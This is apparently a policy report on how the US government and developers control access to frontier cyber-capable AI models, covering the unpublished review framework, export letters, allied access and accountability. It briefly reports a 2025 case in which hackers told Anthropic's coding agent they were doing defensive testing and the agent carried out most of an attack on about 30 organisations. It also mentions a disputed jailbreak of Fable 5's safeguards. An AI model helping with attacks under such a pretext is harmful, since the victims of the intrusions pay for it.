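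The limited stage lasted only 13 days, while Anthropic had held back Mythos Preview for months. But it involved a general-purpose model that OpenAI had been ready to release, whereas in the trusted-access programmes the developer itself chooses to hold a model back.

The best evidence of how officials took part in the selection is an index of withheld records, which the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) sent to Protect Democracy on 30 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the index lists 28 messages to AI companies between 25 June and 17 September, each naming trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. Officials said they withheld the messages because the names came from confidential customer lists that had been sent to ONCD.

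It therefore seems that a developer submitted a list of customers for selection and an official replied with the names that had clearance. The first message was sent five weeks before the framework was finished. It could concern either Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6, since officials approved early users of both that week. The 28 messages fill 46 pages, less than two pages each on average, so few can have contained much reasoning.

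This leaves a hospital or security firm in a weaker position than under the companies' own programmes. An applicant that OpenAI rejects for Daybreak knows who rejected it and can ask again. An organisation missing from the GPT-5.6 preview couldn't tell whether OpenAI had left it off the list or an official had removed it, and the order gives it no right to ask.

### The unpublished framework

The order gave agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* reports that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were reviewing a draft by late July (Coleman, 2026). The final seven-page text is dated 31 July, and ONCD discussed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on 4 August. The White House chose not to publish it. An official told Axios that the text was unclassified, but that this didn't mean officials would "broadcast" it to everyone.

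Outsiders know about the framework from people briefed on those meetings, and Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) collects the reports. The framework covers closed models with advanced capabilities that could endanger national security, but apparently defines neither the capabilities nor the danger clearly. During the 30-day review, the model is kept in a high-security environment, the government logs each use, and even the developer's employees have restricted access. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review.

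That reported definition is broader than the one in Trump's order. The order concerns "advanced cyber capabilities", but a model could also threaten national security through its knowledge of biology or its usefulness for surveillance. Without the document, outsiders cannot tell whether officials have widened the scope or only described it loosely.

The framework explicitly rules out restrictions on open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework was never going to be the right tool for Chinese models such as Kimi K3, because it depends on developers who want to cooperate. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the administration seemed more afraid of a few closed companies dominating AI than of Chinese competition.

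Hoefer is right about Chinese developers, but the exclusion also covers American ones. A US company could publish the weights of a powerful model without the month of review that it would face as a closed model. That is an odd result for a policy meant to protect defenders' head start, because nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are public. The exclusion does less harm while open models trail the best closed ones. AISI estimates that they trail by four to seven months, so officials will usually have seen a given level of skill in a closed model first.

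Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework on 7 August, along with the names of participants and the legal basis. Only ONCD answered within ten days, to say that limited resources would delay its reply. The group sued on 1 September and asked the court to order the records released by the end of the month. In mid-September the two sides agreed on a narrower request. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in November that officials had declined to produce the documents despite that agreement.

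The government withheld all 30 records, 60 pages in all, citing exemptions for national security, commercial secrets, internal deliberations and information protected by a 2015 law on sharing cyber threats. The national-security exemption applies only to properly classified information, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. The government identified an earlier draft of the executive order, dated 24 May, as covering the legal authority for the framework, but withheld that too. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims by early November.

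The White House has argued that evaluations may contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. That is a good reason to protect the NSA's benchmark, but Protect Democracy did not ask for it. Knowing the criteria for choosing partners would not help a developer cheat on an evaluation.

Others have also asked questions that remain unanswered. Senators Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff and Mark Warner were among those who wrote to the administration on 3 August demanding answers, according to the law firm Spencer Fane. In *The Many Open Questions*, published on Lawfare in October, Conner (2026) asked which models the framework covers, who has seen it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

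### Whether a developer can refuse

The framework does not legally require developers to take part. Clause 3(b) only describes what developers "would be able to" do, and clause 3(c) rules out reading section 3 as authority to require a permit. Within days of the signing, OpenAI said it would take part, and Altman wrote that the order got the balance right. Anthropic also welcomed it. Companies had reasons to agree, since participating developers would help write the terms and a working voluntary scheme would be a strong argument against a compulsory one.

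If Sacks is right, Anthropic refused a request in June and lost the use of two models within hours. OpenAI received a request two weeks later and complied. Nobody can show that OpenAI acted out of fear, and a company might agree to a short delay because officials had a sensible concern. But after 12 June every developer knew what refusing could lead to, so agreement is poor evidence that a developer was free to choose.

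The administration has since gathered more commitments of this kind. On 3 December officials met companies that had signed its AI accord, a separate set of safety promises. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic attended. They agreed to form internal teams and hire outside auditors to monitor model safety by 31 December, and the White House said they "will aim to" have independent board committees review compliance by the end of January 2027.

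### What refusal costs

An export order is the quickest penalty, since it can immediately close a developer's foreign market. If the company can't separate foreign users from American ones, the order closes its home market too. Spencer Fane argues that the criminal penalties behind the June directive made the voluntary framework coercive in practice.

Federal purchasing is slower but has a broader effect. Tillipman describes how it could work without any new law. Suppose two developers bid to supply a department with a coding assistant, and only one has put its model through the government's review. Without requiring the review, the department can treat participation as a sign of lower risk and score that bid higher. Once enough departments do this, no serious bidder can skip the review, and a contractor that builds a model into its own service will ask the model's developer for the same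 assurance. FedRAMP, the security scheme for cloud services, similarly began as guidance and became a practical condition of selling to agencies before Congress wrote it into law. Tillipman made this prediction in June using examples from other federal rules, which show that agencies could take this approach but not that they have.

The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk shows how much a company can lose by offending a government customer. The government also ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work at about the same time.

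The September appeals court ruling settled only part of the dispute because the government had used two laws. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under the other law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's November note on the case. The appeals judges split two to one, and on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported.

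The Pentagon's complaint was about limits on how the armed forces could use Claude, not about reviewing new models. The designation was not a punishment for refusing the framework, which did not exist yet. The two are linked by what other developers could learn from the designation. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth drew the connection himself when the Commerce Department acted in June, writing that each passing day proved the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out.

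Some evidence points the other way. The government kept using Mythos models at the NSA and CISA throughout, and it let Anthropic's newest models back on the market in under three weeks. Anthropic has remained one of the two leading developers. A smaller company with one product and limited legal staff might not have fared as well.

### Whether export law covers access to a model

In the order, Trump cited his general authority as president but no statute giving the government power over AI releases. Just Security argues that he could not have made the review compulsory without a new act of Congress or an existing law to rely on. The 12 June directive did rest on a law, but whether that law authorises it is disputed.

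American export rules let the Commerce Department require a licence for a particular transaction by sending a single company a private "is informed" letter, without public consultation. The department had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the letter to Anthropic, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. The department cited a rule on military intelligence users in a short list of countries, including China and Russia, but the restriction covered all foreign nationals everywhere. It also cited a provision that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

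It is harder to show that Claude was exported, because nobody sent it abroad. But the rules also cover a "deemed export", in which a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. For example, giving a French engineer in Ohio the blueprints of a restricted engine counts as exporting them to France. To use this rule, the government has to show that answering a prompt releases the technology.

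The Harvard essay casts doubt on this. When the department revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that the mere possibility of access to a technology isn't a release, because it reveals nothing about the technology. The department has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. A Fable user sees the model's answers but not its weights or source code.

The government has two possible replies. One is based on distillation, in which a competitor asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If this can copy a model's abilities, access begins to look like release. The Harvard essay compares this with ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes recover a program's source code from the finished version, but the export rules don't treat showing the finished version to a foreigner as a deemed export.

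Rozenshtein offers the other reply, treating the model's answers as the technology. The rules cover information necessary to develop certain controlled items, including some tools for cyberattacks, and an exploit written by Fable might qualify. This is the stronger theory, because the user plainly receives the answer. But it would justify a ban on particular answers more easily than a ban on the whole model, and the Commerce Department named the models in its letter. The department would have to argue that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate the dangerous answers from the rest, and that argument would again depend on the disputed jailbreak.

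Controlling the weights would be legally simpler, since they are the technology itself. But the weights never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control would mainly affect foreign employees, some of whom might be repairing the safeguards. The Biden administration had put weights on the export control list, but the Trump administration cancelled that rule in May 2025.

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over a network. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreign use of American online software, and Rozenshtein reads the bill as a response to that. He still calls the legal basis of the June directive plausible on its face, while the Harvard essay calls it novel and uncertain.

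Legion LegalTech, a company affected by the shutdown, sued on 23 June. The case might have settled whether the letter was lawful, but the government lifted the controls a week later. Legal uncertainty does little to protect developers. A developer that thinks the letter unlawful must still switch off its models while it sues or risk prosecution, and a court case takes far longer than most models stay in use. An order with a weak legal basis can therefore be nearly as effective as one with a strong basis.

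### Critics and defenders

Critics on the left and the right have made their criticisms in very similar terms. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from a right-leaning think tank, described the result on 26 June as a licensing regime whose requirements nobody knew, including the administration. The Center for American Progress, on the left, calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. It warns that a president could quietly name one political party's committee as a trusted partner and leave out the other's, or hold back a model while a competitor in which his family had invested went ahead. The centre offers no evidence that either has happened. Adam Conner wrote both this piece and the October article on Lawfare, so they represent one critic's view.

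Just Security argues that the leading developers benefit because they can borrow the government's authority, call themselves responsible and keep smaller competitors from becoming trusted partners. Events since June support this only in part. Large companies saw the draft framework while others did not. But the shutdown and the GPT-5.6 delay also hurt the largest companies, and Altman did not welcome the delay.

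Defenders of the order point out that the review lasts 30 days at most, that it applies to models with advanced cyber skills, and that the president said it does not create a permit requirement. The administration presents the framework as a way to keep America's lead while protecting critical infrastructure, according to HSF Kramer (2026). The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, says the order gives programmes such as OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber a common form and gives officials earlier knowledge of what is coming. On this view, developers were already choosing who got dangerous tools first, and the public has a better claim to a say in that choice than a company does.

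That last point is good, and few critics answer it directly. It would be more persuasive if the public could see how its representatives were choosing.

Sacks had helped to stop the first version of the order, yet he defended the export directive as a reluctant last resort against a company that, in his view, put its product ahead of safety. His defence is an argument for acting quickly, because a jailbreak can spread in hours and ordinary rule-making takes months or years. The Commerce Department took almost eight years to issue its rules on intrusion software. If the government had really found a way to turn Fable into a weapon, a letter on a Friday evening would have been a reasonable response.

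Others fear that fast government action will delay model releases. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that limits on American models could slow innovation and help Chinese developers sell theirs. The delays so far don't support this warning. GPT-5.6 was delayed by thirteen days, a small part of a lead that AISI puts at several months. However, a full 30-day review before every major release, followed by a partner stage of unknown length, would take up much more of that lead.

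The Congressional Research Service, which advises lawmakers, notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that a voluntary scheme may miss dangerous models if developers stay out, if officials draw the criteria too narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the problem. It adds that a government store of sensitive details about many models could attract attackers.

The two sides in the June dispute were closer on the principle than their statements suggest. Days before the directive, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessment shows to be unacceptably risky. On 12 June the company repeated that it supported such a power, as part of a statutory process that is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts. Even the Center for American Progress allows that the action against Mythos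 may have been legitimate. Both object to how officials used the power. The need for speed can excuse sending a letter in June without public consultation, but it does much less to explain why the government was still withholding all its messages about trusted partners in late October.

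## Access for allies and other countries

All the organisations that officials cleared on 26 June to use Mythos 5 were American. Choosing only American partners protects Americans less than it seems to, because American companies use foreign firms' software and connect their networks to foreign offices and suppliers.

### Why foreign defenders matter

In June 2017, hackers working for Russian military intelligence hid malicious code in an update to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian tax-filing program. The code, known as NotPetya, entered multinational companies through their Ukrainian offices and disabled computers at the Danish shipping line Maersk and the American drug maker Merck. A trusted-access programme limited to American companies could have helped Merck find weaknesses in its own systems, but it would not have helped the small Ukrainian firm whose update carried the attack.

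Many foreign organisations don't need access themselves. When Microsoft uses Mythos to repair Windows, a hospital in Lisbon gets the same patch as a hospital in Boston. The case for access abroad is strongest for foreign organisations that own the code, such as a German maker of industrial controllers or a government with its own tax system. Anthropic roughly followed this logic in June, when many of the organisations it added to Glasswing were vendors whose code others, including governments, rely on.

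### Who has access abroad

In April, OpenAI began briefing members of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Axios reported that the aim was to get them vetted and signed up for GPT-5.4-Cyber. Anthropic's June expansion covered organisations in more than 15 countries, which it didn't name. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model.

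The European Union waited longer. On 1 June, Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos* prematurely reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was joining Glasswing. Nine days later an ENISA spokesperson told the Italian news agency Adnkronos that Anthropic had made an offer on 31 May but the two sides had not agreed terms (Pulcini, in *Enisa e Anthropic negoziano ancora accesso a Mythos AI*). The European Commission did not confirm until 10 September that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reported that the two sides had argued for months over the type and scope of access, and that the American export controls had complicated the talks. By 10 September ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin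 à Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

ENISA began testing about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and the delay used up much of the defenders' lead over open-weight models. ENISA also got the older model, because Anthropic did not include the agency when it launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. ENISA advises European governments and does not run their power grids, so its tests protect a grid only if the operator acts on the findings.

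Britain had early access and then lost some of it. Its AISI, which tests models rather than using them to defend networks, examined Mythos Preview in April. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic did not give AISI Mythos 5.1 before launch, although AISI tested GPT-6 Astra at about the same time. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that by 25 September Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

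The change came from the White House, which had asked both companies to withhold their models until American authorities judged them secure, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. The White House reversed the policy on 12 October after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Narayan was confident that AISI would be able to test the latest models, but when a reporter asked how durable the deal was, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

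The October deal restored testing, but it does not by itself give a British water company a model to use. Anthropic's October tiers, which include Mythos 5.1, opened another route for defenders. But Anthropic reviews applications for the highest tier with the US government, so American officials would help decide whether a foreign grid operator could test its own control systems with that level of access.

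### What the June cut-off meant abroad

American and foreign users lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June but did not all regain it at the same time. According to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), the exemption of 26 June covered a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. A French engineer at an approved American bank could therefore use Mythos 5 again, while a French bank could not. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026), but foreign institutions' access to Mythos remained uncertain.

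Close allies got no special treatment. Australia's security agencies were among those shut out, according to HeadTopics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, an account of Financial Times reporting, says the European Commission replied that security was a shared problem and that such measures should not discriminate against partners. The same article says Britain's Cabinet Office ordered an urgent assessment in August of the risks of losing access to the newest models.

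In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) examine the shutdown from the position of countries without a leading AI developer. They argue that it differed from an ordinary supplier failure because Anthropic could not fix it and most customers had no contractual remedy. Customers who rented the model through a large cloud company also lost access, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic and the model disappeared from every platform at once.

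If a Norwegian grid company had been using Mythos 5 that Friday to trace an intruder, a contract with a second cloud provider for the same model would not have helped. The company would have needed a model from another developer, ready to use, and staff who had practised switching to it.

In August, Woodward and Rogoyski accepted that they were generalising from one episode. They expected critics to call it an aberration, and answered that governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown that it works. The White House's request to withhold models from AISI, made within weeks, supports their argument, although it relied on persuasion, whereas the June directive had used law. The reversal of that request in October also supports their conclusion that Britain's remaining exposure is mainly diplomatic.

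### Guaranteed access for allied defenders

Woodward and Rogoyski propose that developers build schemes that let national cyber agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and incident response teams in other countries keep their access when a government restricts everyone else's. Governments would back these schemes with agreements like those that protect energy and defence supplies. The country that produces a model would publish its criteria for restricting it, consult allies first, exempt their defenders and offer a remedy if it broke the agreement.

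Anthropic couldn't sort its ordinary users by nationality in June, but it knows who its vetted trusted-access participants are. With a list agreed in advance, it could have kept those accounts open and closed the rest the same evening. The exemption of 26 June worked much like this, but it came two weeks later and covered American organisations.

The shutdown happened because officials feared that somebody could get past Fable 5's safeguards. That is a reason to close a public model, but a weaker reason to cut off a national cyber agency whose version has looser safeguards by design. A guarantee would be harder to honour if a participant had leaked something or the model was behaving unsafely. An agreement should specify which kinds of emergency it covers.

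Choosing which allies get access would also cause arguments. The Biden administration's cancelled rule on AI exports would have given 18 close allies preferential treatment, and allies placed in its middle tier objected strongly. A list of defenders would be shorter and more specific than a list of countries, but a government left out would have the same complaint.

A guarantee of access costs little money, but the producing country may ask for something in return. The United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China to secure a partnership on computing infrastructure. Yet when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 in September, the model was available only to a set of US organisations, according to the technology site tbreak. The Emirates' large investment and political alignment had not given it early access. Anthropic said it was working with the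 US government to widen access abroad.

European governments have a stronger bargaining position. The Dutch company ASML is the world's leading maker of the machines that print advanced chips, and Woodward and Rogoyski suggest using strengths like this in negotiations.

Even a signed promise may not be enough. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and then kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States, and Russia and China invested in theirs, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars.

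Companies can make promises too, but they have less to offer. RUSI cites Microsoft's pledge to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend cloud services in Europe. A lawsuit might eventually restore the service, but the customer would go without it in the meantime.

### The case for a small circle

American officials reply that every additional participant creates another way for a model's abilities to reach an adversary. The June directive rested partly on this risk, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, describes a single-source report that officials also feared a China-linked group had accessed Mythos and might copy its abilities by distillation. Anthropic said nobody had raised the matter with it.

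Adding participants from more countries to a trusted-access programme means more logins that could be stolen and more legal systems that might compel a participant to hand over its findings. Unauthorised users got into Mythos Preview in April, and a recipient may have leaked Microsoft's early warnings in 2025. David Wroe of the Australian organisation Good Ancestors, who wants Australia to be first in line for access, told a newspaper that he understood why American companies and officials were careful.

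Nationality, however, is a poor guide to who will leak. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent against roughly 30 organisations, and the agent did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The hackers used ordinary commercial accounts and told the model that it was doing defensive testing. Checks on identity, purpose and behaviour address that kind of deception better than a ban on foreigners, which would have excluded ENISA but not a thief using an American account.

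The risk also depends on what the foreign participant receives. If an Australian agency sends requests to a model in the United States, the developer can monitor the account and close it. A copy of the model running in Australia would keep working if access were shut off in the United States, but it is riskier for the United States because it gives thieves another place to steal the weights. Hosted access for named defenders is a reasonable compromise, but it leaves the ally exposed to a change of policy in Washington. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who has urged priority access for Five Eyes partners, thinks the administration's position could shift now that her party has a majority in Congress.

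### National and European models

A country that built its own leading model would not need anyone's permission to use one, and several governments have become more ambitious about domestic technology. Narayan argued in October that Britain needs to develop more technology itself, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. A group of British companies, including BAE Systems and Babcock, has announced plans for a "fully sovereign frontier AI model".

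The table lists alternatives to relying on a foreign developer's service. The costs are Woodward and Rogoyski's rough estimates in US dollars.

| Option | Indicative cost | What a country gains | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a leading model | More than $1 billion for one training run by 2027, plus the computers | Independence from foreign developers | The cost recurs with each generation, and chips still come from abroad |
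| Running open-weight models on domestic computers | Tens to low hundreds of millions | A fallback that a foreign developer can't switch off | Weaker at the hardest cyber tasks |
| Adapting an open-weight model to national needs | Under $10 million per model | Support for local languages and neglected fields | Someone else made the original model |
| Testing models and training staff | Tens of millions a year | The ability to judge and operate whatever models are available | Supplies no model of its own |

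The first option is unrealistic for nearly every country because it takes so much money and electricity. A cluster of 100,000 specialised processors costs $3 billion to $5 billion and draws 130 to 180 megawatts. Isambard-AI, the supercomputer at the centre of Britain's public programme, draws about 5 megawatts. A government that spends billions on a national data centre can still depend on an American chip maker. The EU hopes to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including four or five centres of about 100,000 processors each, but it will import the processors. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that about 70% of the national AI projects it tracked had a foreign partner, and that four-fifths of those partners were American.

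Catching up may cost less than these estimates imply. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that public estimates of the computing power behind its models have typically been too high, and that better algorithms have driven most of the recent progress. This only partly helps a newcomer, because a government can buy processors more easily than it can acquire methods that a company keeps secret.

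### Open-weight models as a fallback

Most countries could afford to run an open-weight model, and many of the strongest such models are Chinese. A government that has downloaded the weights can keep using them whatever the US or Chinese government decides. Much defensive work, such as sorting alerts, ranking patches and reviewing code, doesn't need the best model.

AISI and CAISI found a wider gap for difficult attacks when they tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, in July. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the strongest finished six or seven times. Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice using any of 41 recent flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, while the most capable closed models did so with about 20.

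These figures may understate K3's value to a defender outside the programmes, because the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, which an ordinary foreign customer can't do. K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks, so such a customer might get more help with an exploit from K3 than from a stronger model that refuses.

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that important organisations use at least two suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, and keep an open-weight model as well. These organisations should store the weights themselves and rehearse the switch, so that a shutdown would weaken their defences without removing them. The computers needed to run the model are the larger expense. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors to run K3, far more than a town council or small utility could maintain, so a national agency would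 probably have to run it for them.

Future versions of open-weight models may be harder to get. In July, reports that the United States might restrict Chinese open-weight models led Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others to sign a statement arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite that week. The White House framework reportedly does not restrict open models after release, but that could change. On 16 October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). The draft exempts technology that is already public and would simplify licences for open-source exports, so a country's existing copies look safe, but Beijing would gain more control over the next generation.

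### Fragmentation and exclusion

RUSI warned in June that developers and governments were each setting their own terms of access, with no shared criteria and no recourse for those left out. It expected this to fragment access and exclude countries other than the United States. By September, ENISA had access to GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5 but not Mythos 5.1, while AISI had tested Astra but not Mythos 5.1. Uneven access also affects companies. For example, an energy group with plants in Texas and Portugal might have found in September that only its American security team could apply for the newest model, although both plants ran the same control software.

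The October reversal shows that exclusion can be undone, but it resulted from lobbying by a government with a respected testing institute, and few countries have that kind of influence. RUSI proposes a common vocabulary and published criteria that other countries could adapt, starting with a minimum that developers and governments can agree on quickly. This would particularly help governments without the contacts to negotiate their own arrangements. In India, Reddy similarly complains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the American review adds uncertainty about who will get the leading models.

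Poorer countries have the least to bargain with, and the programmes rarely mention them. OpenAI's $1 billion offer puts American utilities and local governments first. The 15 or more countries in Anthropic's programme may include some poorer ones, but its aim of protecting code that affects more than 100 million people favours large vendors over, for example, a small country's health ministry. Attacks on such institutions can still do serious harm. In 2022 Costa Rica declared a national emergency because of a ransomware attack on its government.

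Restrictions push such countries towards models they can download, and RUSI sees an opportunity for China. Alibaba's Qwen was the most downloaded family of models on Hugging Face, and Singapore's national programme has built on it. Huawei has marketed DeepSeek's models to customers in Africa and Latin America. Regional projects such as Latam-GPT in Latin America, SEA-LION in Southeast Asia and UlizaLlama in Africa are another option. A model that works well in Swahili or Spanish could help a response team explain an attack to the people affected, but the team would need a different model to find flaws.

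Woodward and Rogoyski say a poor country with a small budget should put basic security ahead of AI. The AI-run attacks seen so far have mostly used old weaknesses, such as unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services, and spending money on fixing these almost certainly gives more protection today than spending it on training a model. Countries could also share the cost of computers and specialists through a regional centre.

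A developer could support that approach by admitting one regional response team with permission to work for several governments. Anthropic's second approval for client work and OpenAI's partner programme already allow a vetted organisation to use the model on behalf of others. The team could check a health ministry's records system and return a tested patch, so the ministry would not need its own account, processors or exploit specialists. The ministry would still need someone to install the patch, and donors might find it more useful to pay an administrator's salary.

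## What oversight and accountability these programmes need

Accountability is a relationship in which one party owes an explanation to another, who can impose a consequence. For example, a town that pays an administrator to install patches can ask for an explanation when a patch goes wrong, and can dismiss the administrator if the explanation is poor. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, call the duty to explain "answerability" and argue that it becomes accountability only when the explanation can lead to a correction, a remedy or a sanction.

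Participants in trusted-access programmes are accountable to developers. They describe their work, let the developer keep their data and lose access if they break the rules. Developers are much less accountable to participants. When OpenAI turns an applicant down, or an official leaves a company off the list of trusted partners, no outside body can demand an explanation or change the decision.

### Eight things an outsider could check

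For three arrangements as they stood in early December 2026, the table breaks accountability into parts that someone outside the programme could check. The last column covers the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, as adopted in 2024.

| Part | Question to ask | Anthropic and OpenAI | US framework | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Can applicants read the entry rules? | Anthropic lists the evidence for each tier; OpenAI gives general factors | No | Yes, for which models the law covers; it has no rules on who gets access |
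| Reasons | Does a refused party learn why? | Neither company promises individual reasons | No duty to give any | The Commission must tell a developer the legal basis and purpose of a request |
| Appeal | Can somebody else overturn the decision? | No, but applicants can reapply | No | Developers can go to the EU's courts; the Act gives refused users no such right |
| Record of access | Who can inspect the list of participants? | The company | Officials, who have refused to release it | The Act requires no list |
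| Independent audit | Does an outsider check the decisions? | No published audit of admissions | No | Outside experts can evaluate a model, but not a developer's admissions |
| Incident reporting | Must anyone report failures? | Some state laws cover critical incidents; other reporting is voluntary | Voluntary | Yes, for serious incidents with the most capable models |
| Conflicts of interest | Can someone with a stake in the result help decide? | No published rule | No published rule, and the NSA tests models it also wants to use | Outside experts must be independent of developers |
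| End date | When does a restriction lapse? | No date | After 30 days for the government's early access; no date for the partner stage | No date |

The developers do best on entry rules and worst on everything that happens after a decision. Programmes in other fields show a similar pattern. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) compares the public terms of ten programmes that give academics AI models or computing power. Nine stated who was eligible, but six didn't state how long access lasted, and between five and seven, depending on how strictly one reads the terms, didn't make clear who was liable for its use. The sample is small and contains no cyber programme, but it suggests that providers generally put more thought into admission than into what follows.

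Lavinda's case shows the risk of relying on published procedures alone. An AI company had awarded her research team 25 places, and her university's policy required staff to request permission even for free AI tools. She asked, and 18 days later she had received only an automatic ticket. The university had a policy and a contact address, but its documents did not name anyone responsible for deciding.

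### What the EU can demand

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to hand over documents about a general-purpose model. The request must include its legal basis, purpose and deadline. If the documents aren't enough to judge whether the developer is complying, Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model. The office can demand access to the model and appoint independent experts to do the testing. It can also use Article 92 to investigate a highly capable model that may pose risks across the EU.

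The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026), it can restrict a model's sale or fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after their models' break-ins during tests.

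RUSI contrasts the European Commission's powers with Trump's executive order, under which the US government also examines models, but against a secret threshold. It argues that government access can be legitimate when outsiders can read the terms. The EU's approach is more transparent, since a developer knows what the Commission may ask for, what it risks by refusing and which court can hear a dispute.

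The Act does much less for defenders who want access. It regulates whether a model is safe and properly documented, so a developer can comply in full while refusing access to every hospital in Portugal. A model that is never offered in the EU probably falls outside these powers, which gives a cautious developer a reason to keep its newest cyber model out of the EU. RUSI also reports that developers hesitate to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. Under the EU's code of practice, developers are expected to give outside evaluators "appropriate access", but the code doesn't define the phrase, so developers and evaluators can dispute its meaning each time.

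### One firm, refused four times

Suppose a 30-person security-testing firm in Boston has a second office in Lisbon. It wants to use restricted models on its own systems, and Anthropic turns down its application for Red Team Access.

A firm that was refused access because its testing accreditation had lapsed can see from Anthropic's published list that a recent CVE credit would do instead, and can apply again. But Anthropic also lists grounds for refusal that a new document wouldn't fix, such as a main business that falls outside defence. Unless Anthropic identifies the ground it relied on, the firm can't tell whether to gather better evidence or give up.

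Anthropic already lets customers appeal account bans. According to its *Identity verification*, a customer who thinks their account was wrongly banned can fill in a form and have the company's safety team investigate. This is a weak form of appeal because the reviewers work for the company that made the decision, but a person looks at the case again. Offering the same form to applicants refused trusted access would take little extra work.

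Applicants to OpenAI's programme have had less information. In the thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success* on the company's forum, a security researcher already in Anthropic's programme said OpenAI had refused them even though they passed its identity check. Support staff replied that verification "does not support retries or appeals". A teammate of the researcher got in after a few tries on different devices.

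In a second thread, *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a user described losing Daybreak Blue after more than a month because of the technical fault that OpenAI has acknowledged. The user reapplied as instructed but was found ineligible, and support staff couldn't restore the earlier approval. Such forums attract people with complaints, so we can't tell from the threads how often this happens. But the users describe a process in which support staff have no authority to correct a mistake, even one the company admits causing.

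By late November, OpenAI sometimes offered a second attempt at verification. It also invites approved users to contact support when a safeguard blocks a clearly defensive request, so they can get a person to review a mistaken refusal by the model. Applicants can't get a person to overturn a mistaken rejection.

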